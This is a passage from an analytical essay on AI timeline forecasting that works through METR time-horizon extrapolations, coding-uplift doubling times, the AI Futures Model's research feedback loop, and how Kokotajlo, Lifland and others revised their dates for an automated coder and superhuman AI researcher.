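The important question for timelines is whether the acceleration can continue once AI has sped up most of the execution. As execution takes less time, judgment makes up a larger share of the work, and further gains in coding help less. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, so outsiders can't tell how METR ruled out judgment as a bottleneck.

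## How forecasting models turn the evidence into dates

To forecast a date, forecasters have to replace doubts like that one with numbers. The simplest models extend a single trend until it reaches a chosen level. More complex ones also simulate how AI speeds up AI research. Both kinds depend heavily on two or three inputs that nobody has measured well.

### Extending the time horizon

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The number of doublings still to go is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

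log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings to a month

log₂(2,000/12) = 7.4 doublings to a year

Multiplying the number of doublings needed by the doubling time gives the wait. At METR's November rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, 3.8 doublings take just under 14 months, which puts a month-long horizon in March 2027. At the old rate of one every seven months, the same 3.8 doublings take almost 27 months, which moves the date to April 2028. The table shows the same calculation for year-long tasks, for 80% success and for later starting points.

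| Starting point | One month, fast rate | One month, old rate | One year, fast rate | One year, old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success: 12 hours, February 2026 | March 2027 | April 2028 | April 2028 | May 2030 |
| 50% success: 40 hours, November 2026 | July 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 80% success: 70 minutes, February 2026 | March 2028 | April 2030 | April 2029 | May 2032 |
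| 80% success: 3.1 hours, April 2026 | December 2027 | August 2029 | January 2029 | September 2031 |

The choice of doubling time moves the forecast dates for year-long tasks by 20 to 37 months. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper on whether companies will write their own software, find a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. From the November starting point, that gives August 2027 for month-long tasks and November 2028 for year-long tasks.

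Starting the projection in November instead of February makes the fast-rate date for a month-long task four months later. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months after Opus 4.6, it would have reached about 75 hours by November. Instead it went from 12 hours to 40 in nine and a half months, or one doubling every five and a half months. That isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks and the February figure was very uncertain. Cotra gives it an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and growing from the low end to the high end would take 13 months at the fast rate.

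Errors in the length of the horizon move the dates less than their size suggests, because horizons grow by doubling. If METR's human times are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the dates move by about four months at the fast rate. Naam found a larger gap, a factor of 33, between METR's scale and OpenAI's internal tasks, but that is still only five doublings, or 18 months. He also compares the internal figures with the horizons in the scenario *AI 2027*, which are over 110 times longer, equivalent to about two years of growth. These conversions assume that the gap stays the same. If horizons on companies' own tasks grow more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay keeps getting longer.

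Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) did a similar calculation with a doubling time of 170 days. It estimated that AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in four years, in about 2029, and suggested that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially then. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the speed-up began much earlier, when the best models' 50% horizons were around a week. Either speeding up research takes a shorter horizon than people thought, or the horizon isn't a good guide to when research speeds up.

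### Extending uplift instead

To turn horizons into a date for a milestone, forecasters must decide how long a horizon the milestone requires. For the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years in December 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he had cut this to one year by April because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues were saying it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

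They now prefer to extend coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model follows the excess, uplift minus 1, and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20:

log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 4.25 doublings

At five months each, these take 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table varies one input at a time.

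| Input changed | New value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in August 2026 | 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | April 2030 |
| Uplift in August 2026 | 1.6 | September 2028 |
| Uplift in August 2026 | 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | March 2030 |
| Uplift required | 10 | December 2027 |
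| Uplift required | 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift required | 100 | May 2029 |

The uplift of 1.6 is Greenblatt's estimate for research labour in general. Todd cites it as a correction to the staff's figure of 4. The required uplift of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model.

Mistakes about the end point have a fairly small effect on this method's dates. Requiring five times as much uplift adds only a year, whereas a doubling time twice as long adds 21 months. Unfortunately, the doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt.

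Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration by the staff wouldn't matter much unless it had been growing. That holds if people always inflate the part of the uplift above 1 by the same factor. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the whole uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the early survey figure of 1.25 by 1.5 gives 0.83, which is a slowdown, so there is no excess above 1 to double. The surveys therefore can't measure the growth rate well when they start from such a small effect.

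METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides a check that doesn't rely on impressions. METR randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Anthropic released the two models four months apart. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. The gain over working without AI (the speed multiple minus 1) would then have grown from 1 to 2.6, doubling about every three months. As long as Opus 4.6 helped at all, the gain must have grown by at least a factor of 1.8, so its doubling time was no more than about five months.

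This supports Kokotajlo's figure, or a shorter one. But the pilot had only one task, and success could be measured with a clock. A programmer's week also includes plenty of work that a better model may speed up far less.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Both extrapolations assume that growth continues at a steady rate. The AI Futures Model instead simulates a loop:

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives "effective compute". Software efficiency is how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computation.
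2. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can take over and how good its research taste is.
3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, and the loop starts again.

The last step also has to allow for ideas getting harder to find. In the model,

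growth rate of S = R / S^d

where S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and d sets how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose the company's computing power and number of experiments stay fixed, and taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. R then grows in proportion to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − d).

If m is larger than d, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and m exceeds d by 0.2. Each later doubling takes 13% less time, so in principle an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 23 months. In practice, progress would accelerate until it reached some physical limit. If m is smaller than d by 0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than ten months.

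So a small change in a hard-to-measure quantity separates an intelligence explosion from a gradual slowdown. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, there was a 38% chance that m was larger. Many runs in which m was not larger still reached superintelligence quickly, because computing power and coding labour kept growing too. In the median run, superintelligence came five years after the Automated Coder.

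In August the authors added a retraining delay to their forecasting model, which made very fast explosions less likely in its results. They added it because a company that invents a better training method benefits little until it has trained a new AI model with that method.

### Why horizons might grow faster than exponentially

The Automated Coder would arrive in September 2029 if the 80% horizon was 70 minutes in February 2026, kept doubling every four months and had to reach one year. Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028. Much of the difference probably comes from the assumption that doublings get faster.

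A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog explains one reason to expect that. Plot the quality of work against the time spent on it, and suppose that both people and AI follow straight lines. AI starts higher because it knows a lot immediately, but people improve more with each extra hour, so the lines eventually cross. The time horizon is where they cross:

horizon = (AI's head start) / (people's rate of improvement − AI's rate)

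Suppose that AI has a head start of 10 points and people improve by 1 point per hour. If AI improves by 0.5 points per hour, people catch up after 20 hours, so the horizon is 20 hours. At 0.6 it is 25 hours, at 0.8 it is 50, at 0.9 it is 100, and at 1 people never catch up. Steady increases in AI's hourly rate of improvement therefore make the horizon double faster and faster until it becomes infinite.

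The same reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, doubts that the lines are straight, because AI usually gains less and less from extra computation and, at the high end, more time often doesn't help at all. If AI hits such a ceiling and people don't, people eventually overtake it and the horizon stays finite. But people have ceilings too, and some will never prove a given theorem however long they try.

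The date depends heavily on this assumption. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the September 2029 date becomes May 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median. If each takes 10% longer, it becomes January 2032. The measurements so far don't show which is right.

### How the authors' dates moved

The table gives the authors' median dates for the Automated Coder and, for August, the range between their 10th and 90th percentiles. Only the August forecasts explicitly assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group's earlier published materials implied some allowance for slowdowns, but some of the authors were already assuming none, so the earlier dates aren't strictly comparable.

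| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

The April changes came mainly from faster time-horizon growth and, in Kokotajlo's case, the lower requirement. In August the authors added uplift and revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. For revenue, they extrapolate the relationship between a model's general ability and its developer's sales, then guess what sales would be once coding is fully automatic.

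The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also compare real events with their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which runs about 33 months, from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 51 months, and in February they used this calculation to arrive at mid-2029. They expected growth in training compute and staff to slow too, which would push the date later unless AI made up for the slowdown.

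Press reports about these changes were often misleading. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January 2026 correction in which the forecasters said they had never been confident of AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had already added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% over the following decades can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably come later.

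The new model of December 2025 also caused confusion because it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. That gap is between two models' dates for coding and does not measure how far anyone's AGI forecast moved. Lifland's own forecast moved by about two years. He had never fully believed the old model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly harder coding milestone when his median was 2030.

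Reports can also make the forecasts sound more extreme than they are. Patel introduces Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, but in the interview Kokotajlo gives only slightly better than even odds for that year, and those odds are for full automation of AI research, not superintelligence.

### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. After METR's report on Anthropic, they all expected it in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

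| Method | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | recent pace of AI progress |
| Extend labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 | reports by staff |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | a graph from Anthropic |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a general index of ability | July or December 2027 | reports by staff, or the recent speed-up alone |
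| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | METR's estimate for November |

The last result comes from running the model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Few runs qualified, because such a large speedup was very unlikely under the August model.

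Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, moved the forecast later, because a higher figure for May means slower growth since then. If the speedup rises from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the amount above 1 grows three and a half times, compared with fourteen times if it had started at 1.05.

The six results share much of their evidence, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic, reports by Anthropic's staff or a graph Anthropic published. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, or METR attributed too much of the gain to AI, several results would be too early. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall progress had been only 1.3 times as fast as before. If 80% of that increase was due to AI, AI's effect would be 1.24-fold, hardly more than the authors' figure for May.

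The filtered model also assumes that AI has quite good research taste. In its median run, the AI of September 2026 matches a median researcher on taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November test useful, so the assumption may be too generous for work without checkable answers.

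Lifland and colleagues published within a week of METR's report. They acknowledge that they worked quickly, warn of possible modelling errors, and couldn't reach firm conclusions about why their August model had been wrong. They had lengthened their timelines in December 2025 largely because they expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automatic, as the AI Futures Project explained at the time. METR's report contradicted that expectation eleven months later.

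Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not by much, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He was cautious partly because exponentials are hard to extrapolate, since a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

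### The case for later dates

Erdil mainly doubts that the feedback can last. He told Patel that an explosion requires it to continue through many factors of ten before it stops, with roughly fixed computing power and real data. In the AI Futures Model's terms, he questions both whether m is larger than d and how well extra labour can replace experiments.

The second question can matter more than how good the AI is. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important and AI makes labour 100 times as productive. If each can moderately replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), research output rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output less than doubles, however much labour is added. Patel expects automated research to fit many years of progress into one, which requires something much closer to the first case.

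More computing power would help bring about an explosion in AI capabilities. But in METR (2025), a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, both AI experts and superforecasters thought it unlikely that physical computing power would start growing significantly faster. If they are right, an explosion within three years would have to come mostly from software.

Training data may also run short. Some researchers think much of the progress credited to better algorithms actually comes from better training data, including expensive examples written by experts. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit, mainly if models can't learn well from data that other models generate.

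Gains from reinforcement learning could also slow down. Suppose it uses 5% of a company's training compute, and that this amount grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows fourfold. Its share would rise to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning couldn't grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which developers train largely with reinforcement learning, so a slowdown there would matter a lot.

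A slowdown delays the forecast more if it starts earlier. If METR's 40-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and then doubles every seven months, it reaches a year in February 2029 instead of July 2028. If the slower rate begins in January 2027, it reaches a year in about January 2030.

A reasonable reply to this argument is that companies may find another cheap source of progress, as they have before. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, although growth in computing power didn't speed up. Nobody can say when that might happen again, so a forecaster has to choose between extending the fast trend and expecting a return to the old one.

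Others with longer timelines think the trends measure the wrong abilities. When Erdil worked at Epoch AI, he expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to produce very rapid economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether acting independently is much harder than the specialised skills at which AI had done well. Hong's finding that no leading model met Epoch's standard for an employee fits Erdil's view that it is much harder, although the models were improving quickly.

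### Where the missing skills enter the models

A model can include a missing skill only if someone assigns that skill a number. The table shows how the AI Futures Model handles each of the main doubts.

| Doubt | How the model handles it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence over weeks | part of the time horizon or uplift | a barrier beyond the longest tasks tested so far |
| Reliability | an 80% success rate, when it uses time horizons | jobs that need 98% or more |
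| Judgment | research taste | judgment outside AI research |
| Computing power for experiments | a separate input | little |
| Data | assumed to keep pace with algorithms | a shortage of good data |
| Learning on the job | no separate input | the wait for a new method, if one is necessary |
| Deliberate slowdown | assumed not to happen | laws, pauses and agreements |

Forecasts can fairly easily include a stricter reliability requirement. If the hazard rate is constant, a 98% horizon is about 11 times shorter than an 80% horizon, which adds about a year at METR's November rate. With the falling hazard that Hamilton estimated, it is about 55 times shorter, which adds 21 months. This delay matters more for replacing people in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences than for AI research, where a company can tolerate many failed attempts.

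Halstead and Lifland adjust for some of the other omissions by hand. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He worried, among other things, that AI's honesty and care in reasoning might improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the bottleneck. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown limitations, as he had done with the group's first model.

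Such adjustments can be reasonable, but they are guesses about what the model has missed, and people who start with different views will adjust differently. The doubt about whether AI can learn on the job is the hardest to handle this way, because there is no trend to extend. A forecaster can only estimate how likely it is that this skill is necessary and how likely it is that somebody will develop it in time.

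Suppose a model that leaves out the need for continual learning gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that such a system needs continual learning, and a 20% chance that a company solves it by then, would lower the 60% to 48%. If they are certain it is needed, the figure falls to 12%.
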